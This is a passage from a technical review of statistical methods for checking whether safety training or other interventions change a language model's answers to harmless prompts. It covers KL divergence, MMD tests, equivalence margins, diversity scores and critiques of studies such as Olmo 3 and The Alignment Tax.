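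The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Some safety methods penalise divergence on a set of harmless prompts during training, and a low KL on those same prompts mostly shows that the penalty worked on them. The test needs prompts from other sources, on other subjects and in other styles, because the effects of training on one subject spread to others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared models trained on mathematics with their originals across several tasks, including some that involved no reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning had consistently lower KL than the ones trained with supervised fine-tuning. *Sparse but Critical* found the same ordering on mathematics problems. Neither paper covered safety training, but together they give some reason to expect that supervised fine-tuning on example refusals will change answers to harmless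 prompts more than reinforcement learning would.

The test set should also include harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" or a question about the maximum dose of a common painkiller. A safety intervention is most likely to have unintended effects on these prompts, and a test set with only prompts about recipes and birthday parties will miss those effects. The evaluator should decide which prompts count as harmless before seeing any results. Otherwise, any prompt whose answer changed can be reclassified as one that the intervention was meant to affect.

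Even when the test prompts catch a change, averaging can hide it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test prompts are about medicines and have a KL of 3, while the other 980 have a KL of 0.01. The average is only 0.07, although the medicine answers are almost unrecognisable. Reporting each topic separately reveals the change, as does reporting the worst few per cent of prompts next to the average.

Many published checks are less thorough than those described above. *REINS* (2026), which steers a model's internal activations towards refusing harmful requests, measures its collateral effect as disagreement with the original model on 100 multiple-choice questions per evaluation. Counting disagreements is better than comparing accuracy, because it includes questions that the original model got wrong. But it records only whether the two models chose the same option on each question. Even if they agreed on all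 100, a true disagreement rate of 3% on questions of that kind would remain plausible, and the result would not show whether answers to open-ended requests had changed.

### Tests that need only samples

Outsiders usually can't get token probabilities for a closed model. But they can collect answers from before and after a change and use a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The best-known version for language models is in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which tested whether companies that sell access to Meta's open Llama models were serving them unaltered.

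The test measures the similarity between pairs of answers and averages it over pairs from the first model, pairs from the second, and pairs with one answer from each. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the first average plus the second minus twice the third. It is zero, apart from sampling noise, if the two models' answers have the same distribution.

The sports club example shows why this beats comparing diversity scores. If two answers count as similar only when they name the same event, two answers from the original model match 22% of the time, as do two from the changed model. An answer from the original model matches one from the changed model only 17% of the time. The MMD is 0.10, although the two models' answers are equally varied.

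Two long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token. To judge whether a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is larger than chance would produce, an evaluator can pool the two sets of answers, split the pool at random many times and recompute the MMD for each split. If fewer than 5% of the splits give a value at least as large as the original, the evaluator concludes that the two sets come from different distributions.

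Gao and colleagues tried this on 25 prompts at a time, each asking a model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages. They altered models in known ways, for example by storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation) or by adding a hidden statistical watermark to the output. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the median power (the share of repeated experiments in which a test detects a real difference) was 77.4%. Power was much lower for the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

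The fine-tuning result is the most relevant to safety claims. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B Instruct on 1,000 examples of code, with a small learning rate, and then tested it on the Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time. They conclude that it is hard to confine the effects of full fine-tuning to one kind of input. This is strong evidence against assuming that retraining leaves answers to unrelated prompts unchanged. The training didn't penalise such drift, though, so methods that do might still prevent it.

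In the summer of 2024, they then audited 31 commercial services from nine companies for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 gave outputs with a different distribution from those of Meta's published weights. The results again depended on the prompts. Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B service passed on Wikipedia text but failed on coding problems and chat instructions.

The MMD also shows how large a difference is. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B had a distance of 0.03 from the original, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. To show the size of a safety intervention's effect, a developer could report the distance between the model before and after it, along with the original model's distances to a quantised copy and to an unrelated model.

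Counting the positions where two answers have the same token can make nearly identical answers look unrelated, because one extra word near the start shifts every later token. Two different distributions can also have an MMD of zero under this similarity measure. Like KL, the measure doesn't distinguish changes in wording from changes in meaning.

Most of the newer tests need fewer answers or less text:

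- *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) asks for a single token of output many times over and compares the average log-probabilities that the service returns for the likeliest tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also studies only the first token of the output. Both are cheap enough for constant monitoring, but they have the same blind spot as any first-token check.
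- *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools that an AI agent picks. With a fixed list of options, the statistic is simply the sum of the squared differences between the two models' shares, which is also how to get 0.10 for the sports club.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) collects one answer to each of many natural prompts and scores it under the model that the service claims to run, after fitting the temperature. It needs the claimed model's weights, but no fresh reference answers. An earlier method that it describes, the rank-based uniformity test, also uses one answer per prompt and checks where it ranks among reference answers generated locally.
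- *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compares the distributions of a behaviour score, and an auditor can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient without losing control of false alarms. It also has a tolerance setting, so that it ignores differences smaller than a chosen size. It can only detect changes in the behaviour being scored.

Nearly all of these tests are designed to detect undisclosed swaps or changes to a model. A developer who has just retrained a model already knows it has changed and needs to show that the difference on harmless prompts is small. A test for any difference at all is badly suited to that.

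### Showing that a difference is small enough

A statistical test for a difference assumes there is none and rejects that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it, which a small sample rarely can. With 10 answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test often found no significant difference between the 32-bit and 16-bit models, even though those models do differ. So "no significant difference" may just mean that the sample was small.

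Large samples cause the opposite problem. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) points out that no model matches its target exactly, so with enough data such a test always finds a difference. A careful developer who tested 100,000 prompts would therefore fail a test that a careless developer with 50 prompts would pass.

An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would still count as unchanged, then assumes that the real difference is at least that large and concludes "equivalent" only if there is strong evidence that it is smaller. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests, amounts to calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that all of it lies inside the margin.

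In an example with invented numbers, a developer scores the variety of several answers to each harmless prompt on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after a safety intervention, and subtracts the first score from the second. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts. Before looking at the results, the developer declares that an average change of up to 0.016 is tolerable. The 90% confidence interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.645 × 0.10/√n, where n is the number of prompts, which gives ±0.007 for 500 prompts and ±0.023 for 50.

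| Prompts | Average difference | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within ±0.016? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.004 | −0.027 to +0.019 | No | No |
| 500 | −0.004 | −0.011 to +0.003 | No | Yes |
| 500 | −0.020 | −0.027 to −0.013 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | −0.008 | −0.012 to −0.004 | Yes | Yes |

With 50 prompts, the developer can't support a finding of "unchanged" whatever the average difference is, because an interval of ±0.023 is too wide to fit inside ±0.016. With 500 prompts, the same average difference does support it.

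The results in the last row are consistent because an intervention can have a real effect that is smaller than the developer said would matter. For example, in *NOLLI* (2026), a Korean–English puzzle benchmark, four language models differed significantly between the two languages, by up to 4.8 percentage points, but all four were equivalent within the declared margin of 10 points.

If the developer claims only that variety didn't fall, the lower end of the interval is the only one that matters. "Unchanged" needs both.

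#### How many prompts

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a formula for the number of prompts needed for such a test of a compressed model: ((1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation ÷ margin)². This number is meant to give an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero. In the invented example, it is 242 prompts.

This requirement looks too low. Using 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing each of the two one-sided tests, but a model has to pass both, and the chance of that is only 60% when the true difference is zero. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises the chance of passing both to 80% and the requirement to 335 prompts. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. If the intervention lowers the score by 0.008, half the current margin, the requirement rises to about 970 prompts.

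These numbers apply when both models answer the same prompts, so that the evaluator can subtract one model's result from the other's on each prompt. Singh found that this pairing typically cuts the data needed for accuracy benchmarks by a factor of about four. The numbers are also counts of prompts, not answers, because a hundred answers to each of five prompts would measure those five precisely but reveal very little about harmless prompts in general. To claim that every topic is unchanged, the evaluator has to show that each topic passes separately, with a few hundred prompts of its own.

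#### Choosing the margin

The statistics don't determine what the margin should be, and a wider margin makes the test easier to pass. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) declared two systems equivalent on a five-point rating scale with a margin of 0.25. The interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the systems would have failed the test with a margin of 0.2.

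Two papers handle the choice of margin reasonably well. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies a margin of 5 percentage points by comparing it with the much larger gaps between groups of models, and also reports the results at 3 and 7. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the tightest margin that its data support instead of picking one. For the developer in the example, that margin would be 0.011 with 500 prompts and 0.027 with 50, and readers could decide whether a loss of that size matters.

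Developers rarely do any of this for compressed models. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had a margin set in advance. Nobody seems to have audited claims about safety interventions in the same way, but they have the same form and usually rest on the same kind of evidence, a benchmark score that barely changed.

#### Averages that cancel

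Passing an equivalence test on an average score doesn't show that individual answers stayed the same, because gains on some prompts can offset losses on others. Singh compared two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 percentage points, but one version alone solved 9.1% of the problems and the other alone solved 8.5%. Among 1,707 comparisons from public evaluation records, 145 showed no difference in accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

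The ranking of two compression methods could also depend on chance. In five of eight comparisons, the ranking reversed when the methods were set up with a different random sample of calibration text. To claim that a safety method preserves behaviour, and not just that one model trained with it did, a developer should therefore repeat the training several times.

Changes on different prompts can't cancel out in an average of distances between distributions, because a distance such as the KL divergence is never negative. The evaluator can declare a ceiling for the average KL divergence over whole answers, estimate that average in both directions, and check that the upper end of each confidence interval is below the ceiling.

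A developer without access to probabilities can use the MMD for the same purpose. Liu and Gandy construct equivalence tests for it that start by assuming the two distributions are at least a set distance apart. The easiest way to calculate the threshold assumes that the estimated distance follows a bell curve. They warn that with small margins or few samples, this version declares different distributions equivalent more often than it should. It is therefore least reliable when a developer wants to claim a very small change from a modest number of samples. Their alternative, which resamples the data, keeps the error rate under control but needs more data to reach a conclusion.

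## Different wording versus different meaning

KL divergence and the MMD both rise when a model changes its phrasing, even if its ideas stay the same. To find out whether a safety intervention has narrowed the range of ideas in a model's answers, evaluators usually sample several answers to each prompt, score how much those answers differ from one another, and compare the average score before and after the intervention. Some of these scores measure lexical diversity (variety of wording) and others estimate semantic diversity (variety of meaning). The two kinds often give different results, and each can be wrong for different reasons.

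### Scores that count word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. The simplest wording score is the number of distinct n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams.

Suppose a model answers the sports club prompt four times, with "Hold a raffle", "Run a prize draw", "Sell tickets for donated prizes" and "Why not organise a tombola?" All 13 pairs of adjacent words are distinct, so the score for word pairs is 1.00, but all four answers propose the same event. Another model answers "You could hold a raffle to raise money for the club", then gives the same sentence with "quiz", "disco" and "fair" in place of "raffle". Only 16 of its 40 word pairs are distinct, so it scores 0.40, although it proposes four different events.

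Longer texts repeat more words by chance. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) tries to correct for this by replacing the total with the number of distinct items that would turn up in N random draws from a vocabulary of V tokens:

EAD = U / ( V · (1 − (1 − 1/V)^N) ),

where U is the number of distinct n-grams in the set and N the total number. Karouzos and colleagues average this over sequences of one to five tokens. The correction does very little for ordinary answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000, sixteen answers of 125 tokens contain 2,000 tokens, and the denominator is 1,980. For sixteen answers of 6,000 tokens it is about 61,700 instead of 96,000, which raises the score by more than half for the same share of distinct n-grams.

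EAD also counts repetition within a single answer as a lack of variety. Sixteen completely different stories that each run for 200 tokens and then repeat their last sentence until they reach 1,000 would score only about 0.2. Standard warnings cause a similar problem after safety training. If a model adds the same 10-word warning to sixteen otherwise distinct 50-word answers, the share of distinct words falls from 1.00 to about 0.84, although the ideas in the answers have not changed.

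Self-BLEU measures overlap between answers, so a lower score means more varied wording. BLEU was developed for machine translation and scores a text by how many of its one- to four-word sequences also occur in reference translations. For self-BLEU, the evaluator scores each answer against all the others and averages the results. Self-BLEU is about 0.70 for the four events in one template and 0 for the four ways of proposing a raffle. Larger sets tend to score higher because each answer has more references, so only sets of the same size are comparable.

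### Scores that estimate meaning

Sentence-BERT models turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if the texts are unrelated. Mean embedding distance is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers.

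Paraphrases usually have a high cosine similarity, so this score handles the raffle example well. But embeddings capture the subject of a text better than its exact claims. "It is safe to eat watermelon seeds" and "It is not safe to eat watermelon seeds" typically have very similar embeddings, and different suggestions for village fundraisers all have somewhat similar ones. The encoder that Karouzos and colleagues used, all-mpnet-base-v2, also ignores everything after the first 384 tokens by default, so the score for a long story depends only on its opening.

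The Vendi score uses the same cosines but turns them into a count. The evaluator puts the cosines of all pairs of K answers into a K-by-K table, divides every entry by K, and finds the table's eigenvalues. These are never negative and sum to one, and each gives the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of meaning. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi = exp( −Σ λ · log λ ).

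If four answers form two identical pairs, and the pairs are unrelated to each other, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the entropy is log 2, and the score is 2. If only two answers are identical, and the other two are unrelated to them and to each other, the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and the score is 2^1.5, or about 2.83. This is less than 3, the number of distinct answers, because the repeated answer makes up half the set.

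| Four answers | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | 1 |
| Three the same, one different | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2 |
| One identical pair, two different | 0.83 | 2.83 |
| All different | 1 | 4 |

Researchers often describe the Vendi score as the effective number of distinct answers, which is accurate for this table but misleading for real text. Sixteen paraphrases of one idea, each with a cosine of 0.88 to every other, score 1.93. Ten copies of one answer and six copies of an unrelated one score 1.94. The mean embedding distance is 0.12 for the first set and 0.50 for the second. It makes sense to report both measures, but as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge, agreement between them is not independent confirmation, because both are computed from the same embeddings.

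A natural language inference (NLI) classifier estimates the probabilities that one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. To compute a diversity score, the evaluator subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, averages the difference over all pairs of answers in both orders, and subtracts that average from one. Answers that entail each other score near 0, unrelated answers near 1, and contradictory answers up to 2. The score can detect the disagreement about watermelon seeds that embeddings tend to miss.

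The NLI score can also rise because a model makes more mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Olmo 3 Think model from reasoning before it answered school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 93% to 75% and its NLI score rose from 0.70 to 0.87, while the embedding distance hardly changed (0.051 and 0.052). They attribute the rise in the NLI score to a wider range of wrong answers. Their version of the score also compares the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of the other, and so on. If one answer has an extra sentence at the start, the sentences that follow are paired with unrelated ones, and the classifier will probably label many of those pairs neutral. An NLI score near 1 on long stories is therefore weak evidence that the stories differ in substance.

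The most direct approach is to group answers that a user would consider equivalent and count the groups. NoveltyBench, a 2025 benchmark of prompts that have many good answers, does this with a trained classifier. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) write in *I've Seen How This Goes* that NoveltyBench's main score is the number of meaningfully different answers among k samples, and that the classifier is 79% accurate. They object that when a diversity measure agrees with NoveltyBench's labels, this may show only that two models agree with each other.

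Errors of that size also distort the count. Suppose a classifier wrongly separates equivalent answers a fifth of the time. Given ten equivalent answers, if it compared the other nine with the first, it would put all ten in one group only about 13% of the time. This matters most when a model's range of answers has narrowed, because the errors hide part of the narrowing. People can check the groups by hand for a short list of prompts, and an evaluator claiming that a model has lost ideas should probably do so.

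### How well the scores match human sets

Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant built the standard test of diversity scores in 2021. By Khoriaty and colleagues' account, online workers wrote five different continuations of a text to form a high-diversity set, then picked one and paraphrased it five times to form a low-diversity set. A good score should tell the two apart. The accuracy below is the best that any single cut-off on the score can achieve, and guessing would get about 50%.

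| Task | Distinct n-grams | Sentence embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a prompt | 74.6% | 89.7% |
| Replying in a conversation | 73.8% | 83.0% |
| Ending a story | 74.4% | 86.7% |

Distinct n-grams have an accuracy of 51% on all three tasks in a subset called McDiv nuggets, while embeddings reach 76 to 85%. Embeddings still do clearly better on the full test, which is the fairer comparison because Tevet and Berant chose the nuggets so that n-gram scores would be useless on them.

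Tevet and Berant also collected sets of model answers sampled at different temperatures. On these sets the ranking reversed, with a rank correlation between temperature and score of 0.76 to 0.92 for distinct n-grams and 0.65 to 0.80 for sentence embeddings. A wording score therefore responds strongly to temperature, which has little to do with how many ideas a model has.

Khoriaty and colleagues found that workers tended to pick their most dramatic or specific story endings to paraphrase. The first ending in a low-diversity story set was more surprising to a language model than the first in a high-diversity set (1.15 against 0.98 bits per byte), before the model had read any other ending. A score that responds to surprising content could therefore look better or worse on this test than it should, for reasons unrelated to variety.

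The texts are also only about 50 characters long, and the two kinds of set are extremes. A score that separates five different endings from five paraphrases can still miss a safety intervention that removes one idea in six, and a score that works on one-sentence endings may not work on 1,000-word stories. Before trusting a score on their own prompts, evaluators could repeat the test at a realistic scale, replacing one idea in six with a paraphrase of another and checking whether the score falls.

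### Wording and meaning in the Olmo 3 models

The Olmo 3 study is the most detailed published record of how these scores change during post-training. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of about 7 billion parameters each: the base model, three stages of the Think line, three stages of the Instruct line, and six RL-Zero models, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They tested each on 15 tasks covering summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts. For each prompt they sampled 16 answers at a temperature of 0.6 and removed the reasoning that the Think models write before their final answer.

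Across the 15 tasks, the average embedding distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the finished Think model and 0.11 for the finished Instruct model. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. The Think line lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, which used about 2.3 million examples written by just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line trained on a broader mix and lost more variety during DPO than the Think line did. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, DPO reduced the Instruct line's embedding distance from 0.28 to 0.08.

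Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, but part of it may be because the Instruct models started from a Think checkpoint that had already lost variety. The six RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, although most were also close to it in quality.

They describe the loss as one of meaning and not of wording. The scores for single tasks are less tidy:

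| Task | Wording (EAD): base | Think | Instruct | Meaning (embedding distance): base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
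| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The variety of meaning fell on every task. The wording score rose for both finished models on ten of the 15 tasks, most of all on stories, and fell on the other five. So the claim that wording stays as varied or becomes more varied holds for open-ended writing, but not for most of the mathematics and code tasks or for one-sentence summaries.

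The two kinds of score can also disagree in the other direction. During reinforcement learning, the Think line's last stage, the wording score fell on nearly all tasks while the embedding distance rose on most of them. On XSum, EAD fell from 0.63 to 0.59 and the embedding distance rose from 0.06 to 0.09. An evaluator with only one of these scores would have reached a different conclusion about whether this stage narrowed the range of the model's answers, depending on which score they had.

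Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made the Think models' answers less varied. They suppressed the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section, and report that this did not restore variety on any task. That claim is too broad, given their scores on summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, the embedding distance of the final Think model rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. For longer news summaries it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, against 0.28 for the base model. The summaries also got much worse, so the extra variety may consist largely of errors, and the claim is well supported for stories, mathematics and code. Still, the result shows that changing how a model is prompted can change a diversity score substantially without any change to the weights. The same check is worth running on safety interventions that add a system prompt or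 a hidden reasoning step.

### A score that fell along with wording

Khoriaty and colleagues got a different result with the previous generation, OLMo 2. In their own measure, a base model, Qwen2.5-3B, processes the answers to a prompt one after another, and the evaluator records how surprising each answer is given the ones before it. Surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the text, divided by the length of the text in bytes. It drops quickly if the answers repeat one another, because the model can predict later answers from earlier ones, and stays high if they have little in common.

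The score starts with the surprise of the last answer, averaged over many random orderings. Random gibberish would score high on this measure alone, so Khoriaty and colleagues multiply it by a coherence factor, which is 2 to the power of minus the average surprise of each answer read on its own. The factor is low when the reader assigns low probability to the individual answers.

This measure, progressive conditional surprise, can in principle detect any pattern the reader can learn, such as a shared joke or plot, but it is still rough in practice. In one invented test, scrambled answers of several kinds scored 0.29 and coherent answers of several kinds scored 0.19, although Khoriaty and colleagues intended the coherent answers to score higher. On Tevet and Berant's sets, it did worse than sentence embeddings on all nine tasks, and a larger reader did not help. Khoriaty and colleagues also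 report that they chose the formula after seeing how it performed on those sets. The measure is useful alongside embeddings but doesn't replace them.

They applied it to four stages of OLMo-2-7B: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they sampled ten answers of up to 100 tokens from each stage at T = 1.0 and cut all 40 to the same number of bytes. They dropped the 111 of 300 prompts for which this left fewer than 50 bytes per answer.

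| Prompts | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (150 prompts) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| NoveltyBench (39 prompts) | 0.481 | 0.369 | 0.312 | 0.303 |

The biggest fall came at supervised fine-tuning, and the last stage changed almost nothing. Khoriaty and colleagues also calculated EAD and an embedding score on the same shortened answers. They found that both correlate positively with conditional surprise across prompts and stages, and concluded that all three measures detect the same loss. The correlations don't show how much each score fell, but they are very hard to reconcile with the Olmo 3 stories, where the wording score more than tripled while the meaning score fell by more than half.

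### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that answers became more alike in meaning. Their results on wording conflict, and since both used EAD, the difference must come from the models, the prompts or the way the answers were sampled.

The most obvious difference is length. The OLMo 2 answers stopped at 100 tokens, while the Olmo 3 answers could run to 32,768. Base models are bad at stopping, like the Llama model that moved on to governors and calendar trivia, and they tend to fall into loops in long answers. EAD counts repetition inside an answer, so a base model that wrote sixteen different stories but repeated itself within each one would get a low score. The scores fit this explanation reasonably well. The base Olmo 3 model's EAD is lowest on stories, contested values and WildBench, a set of real user requests, all of which invite long answers. It is highest on one-sentence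 summaries, where the wording score fell after post-training, as in OLMo 2.

Karouzos and colleagues say that output length does not explain why their base model is the most diverse and the finished models the least. That is the order of the meaning scores, so their statement does not explain why the wording score moved the other way. Length can't fully explain that change, because wording also became much more varied on summaries of Reddit posts, which should be short unless the base model kept writing after finishing the summary.

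Temperature probably adds to the effect. At T = 0.6, a model's less likely words are sampled less often, which makes loops more common. This changes a base model's output more than a post-trained model's, because the post-trained model already puts most of its probability on a few options for most tokens. The OLMo 2 study sampled at T = 1.0, which keeps the base model's full vocabulary available. Tevet and Berant's temperature sets show how strongly n-gram scores respond to temperature.

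The choice of prompts explains less. On Alpaca instructions, which resemble the AlpacaEval prompts in the OLMo 2 study, the wording score rose from 0.51 to 0.65 for Olmo 3 Think and stayed level for Olmo 3 Instruct. If the prompts were responsible, the score should have fallen on these instructions. The models also differ, and training on long reasoning examples from two teachers may have taught the Think line to express the same idea in different words. Khoriaty and colleagues had no comparable line to test.

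The most likely main cause seems to be repetition within the base model's long, low-temperature answers, but this is inferred from the scores and has not been tested. A direct test would sample the Olmo 3 models again at T = 1.0, cut the answers to equal length, and count n-grams shared between answers separately from n-grams repeated within one answer. Only the shared n-grams indicate how much the answers differ from one another.

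This problem is smaller when a developer compares a model before and after safety training, because both versions stop when an answer is complete. But safety training often changes the length of answers by adding warnings or cutting explanations short. The developer should compare answer lengths before and after training and, if they differ, repeat the scoring on answers cut to equal length.

### The clusters in *The Alignment Tax*

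A measure of wording can also be mistaken for a measure of meaning. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) studied how alignment training affects methods that detect a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. If the training makes a model repeat itself, the model will look certain even when it is wrong. Liu sorted ten answers per question into what Liu calls semantic clusters. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly, the base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 clusters per question and the instruction-tuned version averaged 3.58.

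Despite the name, the clusters are based on spelling. Two answers go into the same cluster if they share at least 40% of the pairs of adjacent characters that occur in either of them. "It is safe to eat watermelon seeds" and "It is not safe to eat watermelon seeds" share about 90%, so they would count as one answer. "Nothing bad will happen" and "They pass harmlessly through your gut" would count as different answers because they share only about 6%. The rule also chains answers together, so if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into one cluster, however different A and C are.

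The reported clusters may not follow this rule. Requiring more similarity before two answers merge should leave fewer questions with a single cluster. Liu reports the opposite, with 28% of questions in a single cluster at a threshold of 0.3, 40% at 0.4 and 55% at 0.5. For Mistral-7B, a threshold of 0.4 put all ten answers in one cluster for 1% of 200 questions, but in a separate experiment the stricter threshold of 0.6 did so for 63% of 30 questions. The main results look more like what comparing pairs of words would produce than what comparing pairs of characters would. Either way, the clusters measure wording, and the two sentences about the safety of watermelon seeds would still merge.

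The result also depends heavily on answer length. The main experiments capped answers at 40 tokens. When Liu raised the cap for the instruction-tuned model on 50 of the questions, the average number of clusters rose from 3.02 at 40 tokens to 7.46 at 100 and 8.30 at 200. Liu accepts that part of this change is mechanical and argues that the 8% of questions that still have a single cluster at 200 tokens reflect real sameness. Liu may well be right, since the base model has almost no single-cluster questions at any length. But if the base model's average stays near 9.26, the gap between the models shrinks from nearly six clusters at 40 tokens to about one at 200. A headline result that depends so much on the cap is a poor measure of how much variety alignment removes.

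Liu also tried measures of meaning on the instruction-tuned model, with conflicting results. Clustering by embeddings put all ten answers in one cluster for 79% of the 790 TruthfulQA questions, against 40% for the spelling rule. Three NLI models, which merge two answers only if each entails the other, produced a single cluster for 6 to 9% of questions in the 200-question set, against 28.5% for the spelling rule. On 30 questions where embeddings produced a single cluster, an NLI model found mutual entailment in only 19% of pairs. Liu argues that NLI is too strict for long answers that differ in their details, which is plausible, but embeddings may be too lenient for the reasons given above. The claim about alignment depends on comparing the base and instruction-tuned models, and Liu makes that comparison only with the spelling rule.

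On the same benchmark, the wording score of Olmo 3's Think model rose from 0.46 to 0.61 while its embedding distance fell from 0.35 to 0.08. Depending on the length of the answers, a rule based on shared spelling could have classified them as more varied than before.

A comparison against a base model can't isolate the effect of alignment, let alone safety training. Where earlier checkpoints were available, the changes were far smaller. In the Zephyr line, built on Mistral-7B, the average fell from 9.28 clusters for the base model to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and 8.01 after DPO. In the Tülu 3 line, it fell from 9.46 to 9.02, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning.

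Liu attributes the loss in Zephyr to DPO because the share of questions with a single cluster rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage. That is a rise from three to eight questions out of 200, and the average number of clusters fell by about as much during supervised fine-tuning as during DPO. The evidence supports only a narrower finding, that Qwen3-14B, after instruction tuning, often gives nearly the same short answer to a factual question ten times in a row. Methods that treat agreement between samples as confidence will assign high confidence to that answer even when it is wrong.

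## Variety within one prompt and across many prompts

A diversity score turns a set of answers into a number, and the evaluator has to choose which answers go into the set. Sixteen answers to one request for a fundraising idea make one kind of set. Single answers to 500 different requests make another. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, drew this distinction and wrote a formula for each case. The evaluator samples K answers to each of N prompts. If Oᵢ is the set of answers to prompt i, and D is any diversity score, then

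per-prompt diversity = (1/N) · Σ D(Oᵢ)

across-prompt diversity = D({first answer in O₁, first answer in O₂, …, first answer in O_N}).

The first formula scores each prompt's answers separately and averages the scores. The second puts one answer from every prompt into a single set and scores that set.

### How the two formulas can disagree

Each of three hypothetical models picks at random among the answers available to it. An evaluator samples 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, then calculates the average distance between two answers (0 if they are the same, 1 if they differ) and counts the distinct answers.

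| Model | Distance within a prompt | Distance across prompts | Different answers among 16 to one prompt | Different answers among 500, one per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers of its own for every prompt | 0.90 | 1.00 | 8.1 | 500 |
| One fixed answer for each prompt | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 500 |
| The same ten answers whatever the prompt | 0.90 | 0.90 | 8.1 | 10 |

If training turned the first model into the second, only the per-prompt scores would fall. If training turned the first into the third, which might answer every request for advice with "Talk it over with someone you trust" or one of nine other stock lines, only the across-prompt scores would fall. Even then, the average distance would drop only from 1.00 to 0.90, although the model would have gone from 5,000 possible answers to ten.

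With entropy as the score, the relation between the two quantities is exact:

entropy of answers pooled over all prompts = average entropy per prompt + mutual information between prompt and answer.

Mutual information measures how much knowing the prompt narrows down the answer. Within-prompt entropy and mutual information are 2.3 and 6.2 for the first model, 0 and 6.2 for the second, and 2.3 and 0 for the third. When the prompts cover hundreds of subjects, mutual information is usually much larger than within-prompt entropy, so an across-prompt score mostly reflects how varied the prompts are. The score is also limited by sample size. The first model's pooled entropy is 8.5, but an estimate from 500 answers can't exceed log 500, or 6.2, so the first two models get the same across-prompt score.

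The claim that an intervention didn't change harmless answers is about the distribution of answers to each prompt, so the per-prompt score tests it more directly. An across-prompt score is also useful because it can detect a stock phrase or theme that starts appearing in answers on every subject.

### The summarisation experiment

Kirk and colleagues measured both quantities on LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, which they trained to summarise Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned it on example summaries, then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries and used it for RLHF. The RLHF run started from the fine-tuned model and penalised KL divergence from it, with β = 0.05. Comparing the two models therefore isolates the effect of RLHF. Most later studies of diversity don't isolate a single stage of training.

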